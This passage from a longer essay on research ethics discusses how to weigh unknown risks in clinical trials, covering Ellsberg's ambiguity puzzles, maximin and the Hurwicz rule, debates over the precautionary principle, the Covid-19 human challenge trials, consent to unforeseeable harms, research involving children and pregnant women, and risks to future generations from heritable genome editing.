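Benefits can also grow faster than their cause. If the benefit of a drug were the square of its effect, an even chance of an effect of 0 or 4 would have twice the expected benefit of a certain effect of 2. Research is often like this, because a company can drop a drug that disappoints and sell one that works to millions of people. Convexity, as mathematicians call this kind of growth, is therefore a reason to avoid uncertainty only where harm rises more steeply than benefit, as it usually does for a volunteer.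 The liver can handle small doses of many drugs, for example, but damage rises quickly once the dose exceeds its capacity. The volunteer gains little or nothing from a drug that turns out to be stronger than expected.

### Losses that nobody can recover

The worst unknown effects of an experiment are larger than the best ones, because losses often last longer than gains and a permanent loss leaves no chance to put matters right. A volunteer who dies in a trial loses everything that might have gone well for him afterwards, while one whose health unexpectedly improves can fall ill again the next year.

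The difference between possible harm and possible benefit is especially great for healthy people. An unexpected effect could cost a healthy 25-year-old fifty years of life, while hardly any drug could give him fifty more, because he already has most of what a drug could give him. This argument doesn't depend on any theory of evolution.

Some gains are permanent too. Smallpox has not returned since doctors eradicated it, and knowledge from a discovery usually lasts. Refusing an experiment can also cause permanent losses, if patients die during the delay. Some permanent losses are small, and most people would choose a small lifelong scar over a month in intensive care. So permanence counts against an experiment only if the experiment could cause larger permanent losses than refusing it could.

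### When ignorance leans towards harm

*The Epistemology of Technological Risk* (Hansson 2005) gives four considerations for deciding when to take unknown dangers seriously. The first is whether one option is more uncertain than the other. A second bridge between Sweden and Denmark might somehow lead to a nuclear war, but so might not building it. Releasing a genetically altered earthworm that would replace the common earthworm is much more uncertain than not releasing it. Hansson thinks someone could reasonably oppose the release even after scientists had answered every specific worry about it.

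He treats this difference in uncertainty as necessary but not sufficient. The symmetry argument supports this, since a very uncertain option may still be as likely to turn out well as badly. He also considers how novel the action is, whether its effects are limited in space and time, and whether it disturbs a complex system that has reached some kind of balance and that people might be unable to restore. The earthworm does badly on all three. The arguments from working systems and from unrecoverable losses also apply to it, and together they explain better than uncertainty alone why its unknown effects are more likely to be harmful than beneficial.

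These considerations help people decide how much a danger would matter, but are little help in deciding whether it is real. In 1969 a letter in *Nature* warned against producing "polywater", a supposed new form of water that might turn all the water on Earth into more of itself. The substance was new, and its effects would have been unlimited and irreversible, but researchers soon showed that it didn't exist. Hansson points out that if they had heeded the warning, they would not have tried to repeat the experiments, and people might still believe in polywater.

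In the blood-pressure trial, the unknown effects on the forty healthy volunteers can be expected to do more harm than good, but the difference can be small. Suppose each volunteer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a lasting effect that nobody predicted, and that nine in ten such effects are harmful. The expected number of harmful effects is then 0.036 and of beneficial ones 0.004. If the harms and benefits are equally large, the benefits cancel only a ninth of the harms. The remainder is equivalent to about a 1 in 30 chance that one volunteer suffers a lasting harm, which is a reason against the trial that other considerations could outweigh.

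It is less clear which way the unknown effects lean for patients who would take the drug later. Their high blood pressure is dangerous if untreated, and the older drugs may also have unknown effects, so the reviewer shouldn't compare the new drug with an imaginary one that has no unknown harms. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, explains that studies of populations can reliably detect an increase in a disease only if it is about 10% or more. Roughly one person in ten dies of heart disease, so a drug could raise that risk from 10% to almost 11%, or nearly one extra death for every hundred patients, without anyone noticing.

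Still, the older drugs' long record is a reason for patients to stay with them if the new one works no better. But for the woman with the untreatable blood infection, the new compound's unknown benefits outweigh its unknown harms, because she would otherwise die within about a week and might gain decades of life.

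## Whether to assume the worst when the probability is unknown

A committee may be able to name a harm but know its probability only within a wide range. Suppose a few of the rats that took the blood-pressure drug had odd liver readings, and toxicologists put the chance of liver failure in a volunteer between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, with a best guess of 1 in 10,000. Some committee members want to use the best guess, while others want to treat the chance as 1 in 1,000 until someone shows it is lower. They agree about the evidence, so studying it again won't settle the matter.

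### Ellsberg's urns

Parker thought it irrational to prefer the box with known odds to the one with an unknown mixture in the puzzle devised by the American economist Daniel Ellsberg. But Ellsberg held in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) that many reasonable people make such choices deliberately and do not want to change them.

Another of his examples uses a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A person bets on the color of one ball drawn from the urn and wins $100 if correct. Most people would rather bet on red than on black. But most also prefer a bet that wins on black or yellow to one that wins on red or yellow.

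No probability of drawing black, b, can justify both choices. Preferring red to black implies that b is less than 1/3, because red has a probability of 1/3. Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" implies that b is greater than 1/3, because the first has a probability of 2/3 and the second has a probability of 1 − b.

Economists use the term ambiguity aversion for a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones, even when the best guess is the same. It differs from disliking risk. Someone who takes a certain $40 over a coin toss for $100 dislikes risk, even though they know the odds exactly.

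Ellsberg's explanation was that people act "as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely" than they estimate. Suppose someone's best guess is that a third of the balls are black and a third yellow. When he considers a bet on black, he worries there are few black balls and treats the chance as 1/4, so he prefers red. When he considers a bet on red or yellow, he worries there are few yellow balls and treats the chance as 1/3 + 1/4, or 7/12, so he prefers black or yellow.

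The decision theorist Howard Raiffa pointed out that in the two-box version, the player can toss a coin to decide which colour to bet on before drawing from the box with the unknown mixture. His chance of winning is then exactly one half, whatever the box contains, so he has no reason to pay extra for the other box. The economist Klaus Nehring thinks nobody has yet shown that Ellsberg's choices are rational responses to ambiguity. He suggests aiming for robust choices instead of avoiding ambiguity for its own sake.

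Raiffa's coin doesn't help with experiments, though. A volunteer can't toss a coin to decide whether he gains or loses from a drug's toxicity. If the toxicity is at the top of the range, the drug harms him.

### Rules for choosing without good probabilities

The simplest rule is to calculate an expected value using the best guess of the probability. If that guess is a 1 in 10,000 chance of liver failure, the expected number of cases among forty volunteers is 0.004. Critics object that the answer is the same whether the guess comes from a million patients or from six rats.

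Maximin is a rule for choosing without probabilities. It selects the option whose worst outcome is best. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of how this can go wrong. One option is worth 7 in one scenario and 6 in another, while a second option is worth 15 and 5. Maximin selects the first option, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. If the first scenario were 99% likely, the first option's expected value would be 6.99 and the second's would be 14.9.

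Maximin applied to outcomes would forbid almost every drug trial, because the worst outcome of taking a new drug is death and the worst outcome of staying at home is usually assumed to be milder. People can also die at home, however. The pessimists on the committee want a less drastic rule. They accept that death is only a possibility, but want to use the highest probability in the range.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise that mixes the worst case with the best:

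value = w × worst + (1 − w) × best

Here w is the weight on the worst case, between 0 and 1. If w is 1, the rule is the same as maximin. In the encyclopedia's example, the second option has the higher value unless w is greater than 8/9, so only an extreme pessimist would refuse it.

Hurwicz's rule ranks options only by their best and worst possible outcomes. Suppose one treatment is worth 0, 0 or 10, depending on which of three theories is true, and another is worth 0, 10 or 10. The second is much better if the second theory is true and equally good otherwise, but the rule ranks them equally. M-Phi's *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) explains that the assumptions Hurwicz used to support rules of this type become inconsistent after a natural strengthening of one of them, the requirement to respect such advantages.

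People who want to be cautious can also disagree about which worst case matters. Hansson describes a dying lake and three theories about it: iron acetate will save it, it will recover without treatment, or it will die either way. The chemical would do some harm to animals that drink the water. Maximin counts against adding it, because a dead lake and sick animals are worse than a dead lake alone. But someone who wants to minimise the largest possible regret would add it, since letting a lake die that could have been saved is a bigger mistake than adding a useless chemical. Committees face a similar choice when a trial they refuse might have produced a treatment.

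In *Emerging Technologies, Extreme Uncertainty, and the Principle of Rational Precautionary Reasoning*, Beyleveld and Brownsword defend precaution when the probability of harm could be anywhere between 0 and 1. They think regulators may then act against a technology if the harm would be worse than losing its benefits. This amounts to maximin. If a technology has a benefit of 10 and a possible harm of 15, the worst result of permitting it is −5 and the worst result of banning it is 0, so maximin favours a ban. Minimising regret would favour permission, because a needless ban loses 10 and a mistaken permission loses only 5. It is also rare for a probability to be as uncertain as their argument requires. Early in 2020, people knew little about COVID-19, but nobody thought it might kill 90% of the young adults who caught it.

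### Gardiner's conditions for maximin

Since maximin is a poor general rule, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner restricted it in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). He adapted conditions that John Rawls had used in his theory of justice:

1. The decision-makers have no reliable information about probabilities.
2. They care little about gains above the minimum that maximin would guarantee.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
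4. The threats are credible.

Gardiner's everyday example is insurance. A homeowner gives up a small sum to avoid a loss that would ruin him.

Mirror bacteria meet these conditions fairly well, because the expected benefits are small and biologists can credibly explain how a disaster might happen, though they don't know how likely it is. Residents have little to gain from the new compound for the city's water supply, but the chemists have no particular reason to think it dangerous, so it probably fails Gardiner's fourth condition. His principle therefore doesn't explain why having no evidence about thirty years of exposure should count against the company.

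Greg Bognar argued that the precautionary principle is redundant, because treating unknown probabilities as equal and maximising expected value gives the same answers wherever Gardiner's conditions hold. Defenders reply that this treats unknown probabilities as though they were known, like the odds in a casino. *There is no core to precaution* argues that no single rule captures precaution, citing the variety of precautionary practices in navigation. Bognar has a point when the gains hardly matter and the loss is unacceptable, since people who use quite different probabilities will then usually agree. They disagree when the possible gains are large.

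Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, add that real decisions seldom resemble the one Rawls imagined. His decision-makers choose once between two well-defined societies, and one of them is sure to be tolerable. Climate policy has no single decision-maker, the options are vague, and the precautions may be dangerous too. A committee reviewing one protocol is much closer to Rawls's case, but it can't assume that refusing is always tolerable. During a pandemic, either approving or refusing a vaccine trial might lead to deaths.

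### Peterson's argument against precautionary decisions

The philosopher Martin Peterson thinks no restriction of this sort can make precaution a sound decision rule. *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making* (Peterson, 2007) begins with the Northwick Park trial. Peterson agrees that the staff should have dosed the volunteers one at a time, but he thinks a rule against proceeding without enough knowledge would prohibit most clinical trials, and that the benefits of trials justify some accidents.

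Peterson also gives a formal argument that combines two conditions. Under his precaution condition, people should prefer whichever of two acts is less likely to have a fatal outcome, provided that the fatal outcomes are equally bad. "Fatal" can stand for any outcome beyond a chosen level of badness. Under what he calls the Archimedean condition, if a less serious outcome, such as a headache, becomes more likely, some reduction in the chance of a fatal one would exactly make up for it.

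The Archimedean and precaution conditions conflict. Suppose one treatment kills 2% of patients and cures the rest completely. Another kills slightly fewer but leaves some survivors with headaches. Under the Archimedean condition, the two are equally good at some death rate for the second treatment, perhaps 1.9%. Under the precaution condition, the second is better at that rate because it kills fewer people. Peterson's full proof also uses two standard conditions, that people should prefer an act that is never worse and sometimes better, and that they should be able to rank all acts consistently. He concludes that we should give up the precaution condition.

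In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, Boyer-Kassem (2017) replies that people who accept precaution are inconsistent only with the Archimedean condition, which they already reject because they think some outcomes are too bad to trade against ordinary benefits. He also objects that Peterson's most refined version of precaution compares only the single most likely fatal outcome of each act. For example, suppose there are two ways to repair a leaking nuclear plant. The first would kill the repair team in eight different situations, each with a 5% chance, and the second would kill them in one situation with a 20% chance. Peterson's condition favours the first repair because 5% is less than 20%, although its total chance of killing the team is 40%.

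Peterson (2017) stood by his conclusion in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*. Boyer-Kassem (2017) reports in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* that Peterson nevertheless accepted that the idea behind the Archimedean condition conflicts with precaution. Choosing between the condition and precaution is then a question of values, and most people's habits favour Peterson. For example, they drive to the cinema, accepting a tiny extra chance of death for an evening's entertainment.

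His argument does not affect the pessimists on the liver committee, because they can accept such trades too. They might treat a 1 in 10,000 chance as 1 in 1,000 and then weigh it against the benefits as usual. They would give up more benefit for safety than their colleagues would, but not an unlimited amount.

Peterson prefers to apply caution to beliefs. In risk assessment, he prefers false alarms to missed dangers, and he thinks the researchers at Northwick Park would have been more careful if they had believed the antibody dangerous until evidence showed otherwise. This could exaggerate the risk when several people adjust the same estimate. If the toxicologists report 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000 to be safe, and the committee then multiplies that by ten for the same reason, it ends up with 1 in 100. It seems better for the toxicologists to report the whole range and let the committee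 decide how cautious to be.

### The coronavirus challenge trials

In an ordinary late-stage vaccine trial, researchers recruit many thousands of volunteers, vaccinate some of them, and wait to see who falls ill. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* (Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith, 2020) proposed deliberately exposing a much smaller group to the virus, which might save many months. *SARS-CoV-2 challenge studies* (Bull, Jamrozik and colleagues, 2020) warned that reviewers would have to evaluate the risks while the evidence about them was changing rapidly.

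Several prominent critics thought researchers knew too little about the disease. Christine Grady pointed out that nobody knew why some patients fell seriously ill and others didn't, and said judging the risk acceptable for a whole age group was "a little bit too fast for me". Matthew Memoli, who ran trials at the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, thought researchers should understand a disease before giving it to someone on purpose, so that they know the risk is reasonable. Holly Fernandez Lynch said minimising risk was much harder without that understanding or any proven treatment. Steel and colleagues noted that these remarks, made to journalists, could support several different arguments.

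One objection to infecting volunteers before doctors had a treatment is that it would expose them to gratuitous risk. Steel and colleagues answer that researchers must minimise risks only as far as the purpose of the study allows, and the purpose of this study was speed. They think researchers should wait if regulators are about to approve an excellent treatment, but not indefinitely. They compare this with ordinary vaccine trials, which also expose people to the possibility that a vaccine will make the disease worse, and which nobody proposed to delay until there was a cure. The comparison only partly succeeds, because volunteers in ordinary trials may catch the virus from their neighbours, but researchers don't give it to them.

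Some volunteers may be at high risk without knowing it. A few healthy young patients had died of strokes, perhaps because of an unknown genetic variant. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a variant that gives them a 30% chance of dying, and everyone else has almost no chance. The average risk is then about 0.03%. Steel and colleagues think researchers should use this average for every volunteer as long as nobody can tell who has the variant. A doctor does the same when she prescribes a useful drug that she knows will seriously harm a few patients she can't identify in advance.

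This is the right way to calculate each volunteer's risk. But the doctor's patients usually stand to benefit from the drug, whereas a healthy volunteer gains nothing from being infected. Researchers should also consider how soon they could identify the people at risk. If a test for this would be ready in a month, they have a good reason to wait, even if the average risk is acceptable now.

### Working out the pessimistic case

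The best guess at the death rate for infected people in their twenties was 0.03%, with a range of 0.003% to 0.3%. Steel and colleagues accepted, for the sake of argument, the 1% cap and the limit based on kidney donation. An opponent might argue that the trial was too dangerous because reviewers should act on the worst case.

Hurwicz's formula shows how pessimistic someone would have to be. The "worst" and "best" are the two ends of the range, and the right-hand column gives the result if the top of the range were 3%.

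| Weight on the worst case | Risk of death if the range is 0.003% to 0.3% | Risk of death if the range is 0.003% to 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| One third | 0.10% | 1.00% |
| One half | 0.15% | 1.50% |
| 1 | 0.30% | 3.00% |

The most pessimistic figure in the actual range is less than a third of the 1% cap, so no weighting of the range can break the cap. If the top of the range were 3%, giving that figure a weight of about one third would be enough. How much weight to give the pessimistic figure therefore matters less here than where the range ends.

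Pessimism makes more difference under the kidney donation standard. Well under one donor in a thousand dies, so giving the worst case a weight of one third puts the estimated risk above that limit, even with the actual range. Steel and colleagues stay within both limits by using the best guess, but a pessimist who accepted the kidney standard would have to oppose the trial.

Even a neutral person might want a figure higher than 0.03%, because a tenfold rise would add much more risk than a tenfold fall would remove. This holds even if, as Steel and colleagues argue, the true risk could turn out to be lower as easily as higher. They cite newer data suggesting 0.007%. If the risk had a one in four chance of being 0.003%, a one in two chance of being 0.03% and a one in four chance of being 0.3%, the expected risk would be about 0.09%, three times the middle figure. If 100 volunteers became infected,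 the chance that at least one would die would be about 3% at the best guess of 0.03% and about 26% at 0.3%.

All these figures are for deaths. Solbakk and colleagues objected that there was almost no evidence about the virus's long-term effects, and weighting the range for deaths differently can't account for those effects. If the 1% cap covers all serious harm, it also includes severe illness, which is usually more common than death.

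### Who may choose to be pessimistic

Steel and colleagues would let reviewers be pessimistic on behalf of children and adults who can't decide for themselves, but not on behalf of competent adults. They think competent adults should choose their own reasonable approach to the uncertainty, so one might decline because of the worst case while another volunteers because the best guess is good enough.

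Lara Buchak, one of the three authors, had already defended a similar view in more general terms in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019). She describes a student who values success as a musician at 10, success as a lawyer at 1, and failure at 0. The chance of success is 10% in music and 99% in law, so the expected values are 1 and 0.99. A cautious student might give success less weight than its probability, for instance by squaring the probability. Music is then worth 0.1 and law about 0.98. Buchak thinks either choice is reasonable, but that studying law would be too cautious if the chance of success in music were 98%, and studying music would be too reckless if it were 0.1%.

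Buchak thinks that when people decide for someone whose attitude to risk they don't know, they should presume that person is as cautious as anyone can reasonably be. This supports treating children differently from adult volunteers. It also suggests more caution about third parties, such as the families of staff who look after infected volunteers, because nobody has asked those families how they feel about the risk.

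Buchak's view also makes uncertainty less important than it looks. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, Buchak (2023) distinguishes pessimism about unknown probabilities from giving extra weight to bad outcomes, and concludes that the second is a better foundation for precaution. Someone who gives extra weight to bad outcomes would worry as much about a known 0.03% chance of death as about an estimated one. They would object to the trial because volunteers might die, not because the probability of death is unknown.

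The case for letting adults choose is strong if the committee has already checked the range of risk estimates. A volunteer's temperament can determine whether she acts on a risk of 0.03% or 0.3%, but whether 3% is possible depends on the evidence. Reviewers should also expect volunteers to be unusually optimistic. Nearly 30,000 people had signed up with 1Day Sooner, a group that campaigned for challenge trials, so a trial that needed 100 of them could fill its places entirely with people who ignored the worst case. Steel and colleagues answer that a neutral person could reasonably join too, so the trial doesn't depend on anyone being reckless.

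The cap on risk is harder to reconcile with the view that competent adults should decide how to deal with uncertainty, because it isn't obvious why they shouldn't also decide how much risk to accept. Someone who supports the cap because people misjudge their own interests might expect them to misjudge uncertain risks as well. A cap on what researchers may do, whatever the volunteers think, would avoid this inconsistency, but the researchers or the committee would then have to decide which figure in the range of risk estimates to compare with the cap.

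In one such case, a volunteer is so pessimistic that she treats her chance of death as above 1%, although the researchers' best guess is well below that. She still wants to take part to help other people. The paper's authors could not agree on whether the cap should exclude her. It would be odd to turn her away and accept an equally healthy optimist, since her pessimism doesn't make the virus more dangerous to her. It is probably better to use the committee's figure for both. Volunteers' own attitudes could then determine whether they join, but not whether the trial is within the cap.

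### What happened to the volunteers

The first Covid-19 vaccines didn't need challenge trials. According to *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies*, infections rose so quickly in the autumn of 2020 that by November Pfizer and Moderna could report from ordinary trials that their vaccines were more than 90% effective. In the summer, when infections were falling in Britain, nobody could have been sure that ordinary trials would finish so soon.

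British researchers went ahead with a COVID-19 challenge trial in March 2021 to learn more about the infection. They put a small dose of the virus into the noses of 36 healthy, unvaccinated people aged 18 to 29 who were thought never to have caught it. Two turned out to have been exposed already, and 18 of the other 34 became infected. Sixteen of the 18 had mild or moderate symptoms, and none became seriously ill. Most of the 18 lost some or all of their sense of smell, and a few had not fully recovered it six months later. In a second trial, Oxford researchers gave the virus to people who had already had COVID-19, and could not reliably infect them even with doses 10,000 times as large.

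None of the 18 infected people became seriously ill, but this is weak evidence about the disputed range. By the formula behind the rule of three, it is consistent with a risk of serious illness of up to about 15%. Much larger studies of ordinary patients provided far better evidence about deaths.

The researchers on the first trial also tested the volunteers' memory, planning and reaction speed by computer before the infection and for up to a year afterwards. Compared with their own earlier scores, the infected volunteers did worse than the uninfected ones, especially on memory and planning. The difference was small, and no volunteers reported lasting problems with their thinking. A committee using the 1% cap would have to decide whether a decline that volunteers don't notice is a serious harm. If it is, the infected volunteers' risk of serious harm was probably well above 1%, although the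 estimates of the death rate were never close to that.

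## Consent to unknown risk, and risk to people who cannot consent

In March 2021, volunteers in the British challenge trial let researchers put the coronavirus into their noses. Nobody could have told them beforehand that those who caught it would do slightly worse on tests of memory and planning. They consented to this effect if it was enough to know that the trial might have effects nobody had foreseen, but not if people can consent only to effects they know about.

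### What a volunteer has to understand

The argument that they did not consent is short:

1. Consent to an experiment is valid only if the volunteer understands its risks.
2. Nobody can understand a risk that nobody knows about.
3. So nobody can validly consent to an experiment with unknown risks.

In 2020, the bioethicist Kerry Bowman, quoted by Steel and colleagues, doubted the quality of anyone's consent "if we don't understand the virus itself". Two AIDS advocacy organisations also thought that year that valid consent might be impossible until researchers knew more about the disease.

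Steel and colleagues reject the first premise. Researchers study a question because they don't know the answer, so the premise would invalidate consent to a great deal of research. It would also make many older studies unethical because their researchers turned out to be mistaken about the risks. In their view, consent can be valid even if the researchers' understanding is completely wrong, provided it was the best anyone had and they told the volunteers both what they knew and what was uncertain.

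This reply defeats the premise as it stands, but ignorance may still weaken consent. Consent matters partly because it allows researchers to expose a volunteer to a hazard without wronging her. It is also some evidence that the trial is a reasonable choice for her, since she knows better than any committee how much she would mind a month of headaches. Ignorance can leave the permission intact, but it weakens the evidence, because she can't judge how much she would mind something that nobody can describe. A committee that trusts volunteers' judgement about familiar risks therefore has less reason to trust it about unknown ones.

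Consent to something unspecified also has limits. A diner who orders the chef's surprise menu can't complain if he gets tripe, but he hasn't agreed to eat fish the chef suspects is spoiled, or to face a serious danger that never occurred to him. The man who signed a form listing two side effects and then developed a third is in a similar position. If the form also warned of unforeseeable effects, he agreed to an unexpected rash, but it is less clear that he agreed to permanent infertility.

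Researchers can reduce this problem by saying how bad an unknown harm could be, even though they can't say what it would be. They could tell a participant that an unforeseen effect might be permanent or fatal, and that about five in 1,000 participants had a serious adverse event in the pooled British trials discussed earlier. They should add that his drug could be more harmful than the drugs in those trials. This gives him information he can weigh, unlike a warning that "there may be unforeseeable risks."

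### Hearing "probably safe"

Suppose a researcher truthfully tells a volunteer, "We do not know what this drug does after a year." The volunteer reasons that nobody would let her take it if it were dangerous, and concludes that it is probably safe. Steel and colleagues want volunteers to understand the risks, including the range of uncertainty, so by their standard a true statement isn't enough if the volunteer misunderstands it.

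A committee's approval gives a volunteer some evidence that a trial is safe. But the committee may have approved the trial partly because competent adults can decide for themselves about uncertain risks. If each relies on the other, nobody has judged whether the unknown part of the risk is acceptable.

The simplest remedy is to ask the volunteer to explain the trial in her own words. If she says that the drug must be safe because the committee approved it, the researcher can explain that the committee had no data beyond six months in animals. If she still believes this, the researcher should probably turn her away, as he would a volunteer who expected the drug to cure her asthma.

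People can also make the opposite inference. Dorey, Theodosiou and colleagues (2023), in *Qualitative interview study exploring the perspectives of pregnant women*, asked twelve women at a British antenatal clinic about a proposed challenge study. Researchers would put drops of a live bacterium, *Neisseria lactamica*, into pregnant women's noses and see whether their babies picked it up. More than 40% of children aged one to two carry this bacterium harmlessly, and it can displace a related bacterium that causes meningitis. Researchers had safely given it to over 400 adults, none of them pregnant.

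The women treated uncertainty about harm much as they would have treated a known risk. They struggled to justify taking part when staff could not guarantee that there was no risk. One said that even a small risk to her baby was "not tolerable", and another pointed out that she would enter the study knowingly but her baby would not. Even so, eleven of the twelve would in principle have taken part. They were also reassured by the study's entry rules, which they trusted to exclude them if it was unsafe for them. The same people could therefore give too much weight to an unknown risk and also rely on the researchers' approval.

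Dorey and colleagues call this a conflation of uncertainty with risk, since an unknown effect may turn out to be harmless. Some of the women do seem confused, because they appeared to think the study less risky when researchers proposed less invasive ways of taking samples, although the bacteria would have been the same. But Steel and colleagues find it appropriate to treat an uncertain risk as though it were high when deciding for someone who can't, so a woman who does this for her baby may understand the situation perfectly well. Since nearly all of the women were still willing to join, most seem to have treated uncertainty as a pro tanto reason against joining. Twelve answers to a hypothetical question can't establish how common that attitude is.

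The interviews influenced the real study. The researchers offered home visits, took blood from the umbilical cord instead of the baby, and stopped following the families four months after birth. The shorter follow-up made the study easier to join, but it also meant the researchers would learn less about late effects.

### Deciding for a child

A trustee may not gamble with a client's savings as he might with his own, and Steel and colleagues think anyone who decides for a child should be similarly cautious. Burns argues in *The ethics of child participation in significantly risky non-therapeutic research* that healthy children may sometimes take part in studies whose risk is "significant or unknown".

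He imagines an Ebola vaccine that has worked in adults without killing any of them, though it has some small known potential to kill and perhaps other unknown risks. To stop an epidemic in West Africa, doctors must vaccinate children too, so somebody has to test the vaccine in healthy children. Burns gives four reasons for allowing it:

- Adults already expose children to risks, for example by driving them to the shops.
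- Children in West Africa face much greater everyday dangers than children in Australia, so the added risk is relatively small for them.
- They and their families would benefit from a working vaccine, and even a bad result would keep other children from receiving a dangerous one.
- Some older children understand enough to give meaningful consent, and parents can judge the interests of younger ones with the help of doctors and an independent guardian.

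The comparison with everyday risk doesn't support the study by itself. Burns puts a child's risk of severe or catastrophic harm from everyday activities at between 1 and 60 in a million, and admits that the vaccine study could be much riskier. If 1,000 adults had taken the vaccine and none had died, the risk of death could still, by the rule of three, be as high as 3,000 in a million, fifty times the top of Burns's range. Children might also react differently from adults.

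Burns's argument about relative risk is worse. An extra 1 in 1,000 chance of death kills, on average, one child in 1,000, whether the other children in the village are healthy or dying of malaria. If high background mortality made added risk more acceptable, researchers would have a reason to run their most dangerous studies in the poorest places. Burns compares these children with a terminally ill child in a risky drug trial, but the ill child may accept the risk because the drug might cure her, whereas an Ebola vaccine does not protect against malaria.

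The benefit to the children is a much better reason to enrol them. Suppose a child in the epidemic has a 1 in 200 chance of catching Ebola, and half the children who catch it die. Without a vaccine, her risk of dying from Ebola is 1 in 400. If the vaccine has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing her and prevents most infections, she is safer in the study. A cautious guardian could enrol her, because caution applies to the risk of Ebola as well as the risk of the vaccine. A child in Australia has almost no chance of catching Ebola, so a cautious guardian there should refuse. Burns would also limit an Australian study to mature adolescents who want to help others.

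The two sides therefore disagree mainly about studies that offer the child little or no benefit. Burns thinks such research is almost certainly unjustifiable if it is significantly risky and the child can't give good consent. He also wants researchers to recruit the children most able to understand before any others, avoid large payments to families, and not seek out orphans.

If trials always exclude people who need protection, however, doctors end up treating them without evidence. Dorey and colleagues cite a review of 172 drugs that the FDA approved between 2000 and 2010, in which the risk of damage to a fetus was undetermined for about 168. Women who need such drugs in pregnancy face the unknown hazard anyway, often without the monitoring that a trial would provide. A trial could expose a few consenting women to the hazard and spare many others. That is a strong reason to include pregnant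 women, though the problem remains that the fetus hasn't consented.

### Hazards imposed on people outside the experiment

Parents can consent to an experiment on behalf of their child, but nobody consents on behalf of a stranger who might catch a pig virus from a transplant patient. On one view, an experimenter can wrong the stranger by exposing him to this risk even if he never falls ill, just as someone who throws a brick off a building without looking wrongs the people below even if it misses them.

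Drivers expose pedestrians to a small chance of death without asking them, so a right against every such risk would forbid ordinary activities like driving. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small the chance of violating someone's rights must be before imposing that chance is no longer itself a violation. He found no obvious place to draw the line in theories of natural rights. He argued that paying for any damage isn't enough, because people would still live in fear of some harms. He thought a society might ban certain risky activities but should compensate people whom the ban seriously disadvantages, such as someone with epilepsy who may not drive.

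Hansson instead thinks everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, which others may override if the exposure belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that benefits that person. For example, pedestrians put up with cars because they also need ambulances, buses and deliveries. Medical research could be part of such a system, since almost everyone takes medicines that somebody once tested without knowing all their dangers. This would justify exposing third parties to a modest unknown hazard, but not the water company's experiment, from which the residents gain nothing.

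Stephen John's *In Defence of Bad Science and Irrational Policies* (2010) defends precaution against the complaint that it ignores the harms of waiting. He argues that precaution makes better sense as a matter of justice between people who create environmental hazards and people who have to live with them. If so, ignorance matters because a company that releases a poorly understood chemical, and waits for somebody to prove it harmful, makes its neighbours bear the risk of what it doesn't know. John is right not to rely on a simple distinction between causing harm and allowing it, since a patient who dies because a committee refused a trial has a complaint too.

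### Genes that children pass on

Heritable genome editing can expose people who will be born decades from now to risks they can't consent to. Scientists change the DNA of an egg, a sperm or an embryo and use it to start a pregnancy, so the child may pass the change on. Existing gene therapies change other cells, such as blood stem cells, and the patient's children don't inherit the changes. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first babies born from edited embryos. He had used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to try to protect them from HIV. Nobody has shown that it worked, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison.

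Scientists worry most about two kinds of mistake when editing embryos. The editing tool may change DNA in the wrong place, or it may change only some of the embryo's cells, which is called mosaicism. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) explains why mosaicism is hard to detect. Scientists can remove and check a few cells, but those may differ from the remaining cells, and checking every cell would destroy the embryo. If the unedited cells form the liver, an edit meant to prevent liver disease might fail.

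Some mistakes would leave the edited child healthy but could make her descendants ill. Suppose the tool breaks one copy of a gene that nobody was examining. People usually have two copies of a gene, and for many genes one working copy is enough, so the edited girl grows up healthy. Each of her children has a 1 in 2 chance of inheriting the broken copy, and each grandchild has a 1 in 4 chance. If two of her grandchildren who are cousins have a child together, the chance that both carry the broken copy is 1 in 16, and the chance that their child inherits two broken copies is 1 in 64. That child, born perhaps eighty years after the edit, could be the first person it makes ill. The illness could also appear sooner if the edited woman has children with someone who carries a broken copy of the same gene. If one person in 100 is a carrier, each of her own children has a 1 in 400 chance of inheriting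 two broken copies.

A mistake confined to the cells that become her eggs would also leave her unharmed and affect only her descendants. Kass's objection that only human births could reveal the dangers of IVF applies here too, except that the dangers would take several generations to appear.

Even without gene editing, every child has several dozen mutations that neither parent had, and some of these cause disease generations later. So the mere possibility of a hidden mutation can't rule out editing unless it also rules out having children. Someone who accepts natural conception as the baseline should ask whether editing adds many mutations, or worse ones.

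Some people defend germline editing as treatment for the embryo. *Human germline editing in the era of CRISPR-Cas* objects that this can't justify passing edited genes to the embryo's descendants, because they aren't the patient. If such treatment can be justified at all, it would be better to avoid passing the change on. The objection is right that the descendants aren't the patient, but it doesn't show that they lose anything. By the non-identity argument, most of them would never have existed without the edit, so there is no more reason to say it harmed them than to say it benefited them.

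### Why nobody can promise follow-up

Since harms might appear late in life or in later generations, several expert bodies have suggested monitoring edited people and their descendants. Such monitoring has been difficult with other new fertility treatments. According to *Initial heritable genome editing*, some parents in earlier studies refused to let researchers monitor their child, some withdrew their consent later, and researchers lost touch with others who had moved. Families with healthy-looking children would probably lose interest quickly, and the children can refuse when they are old enough.

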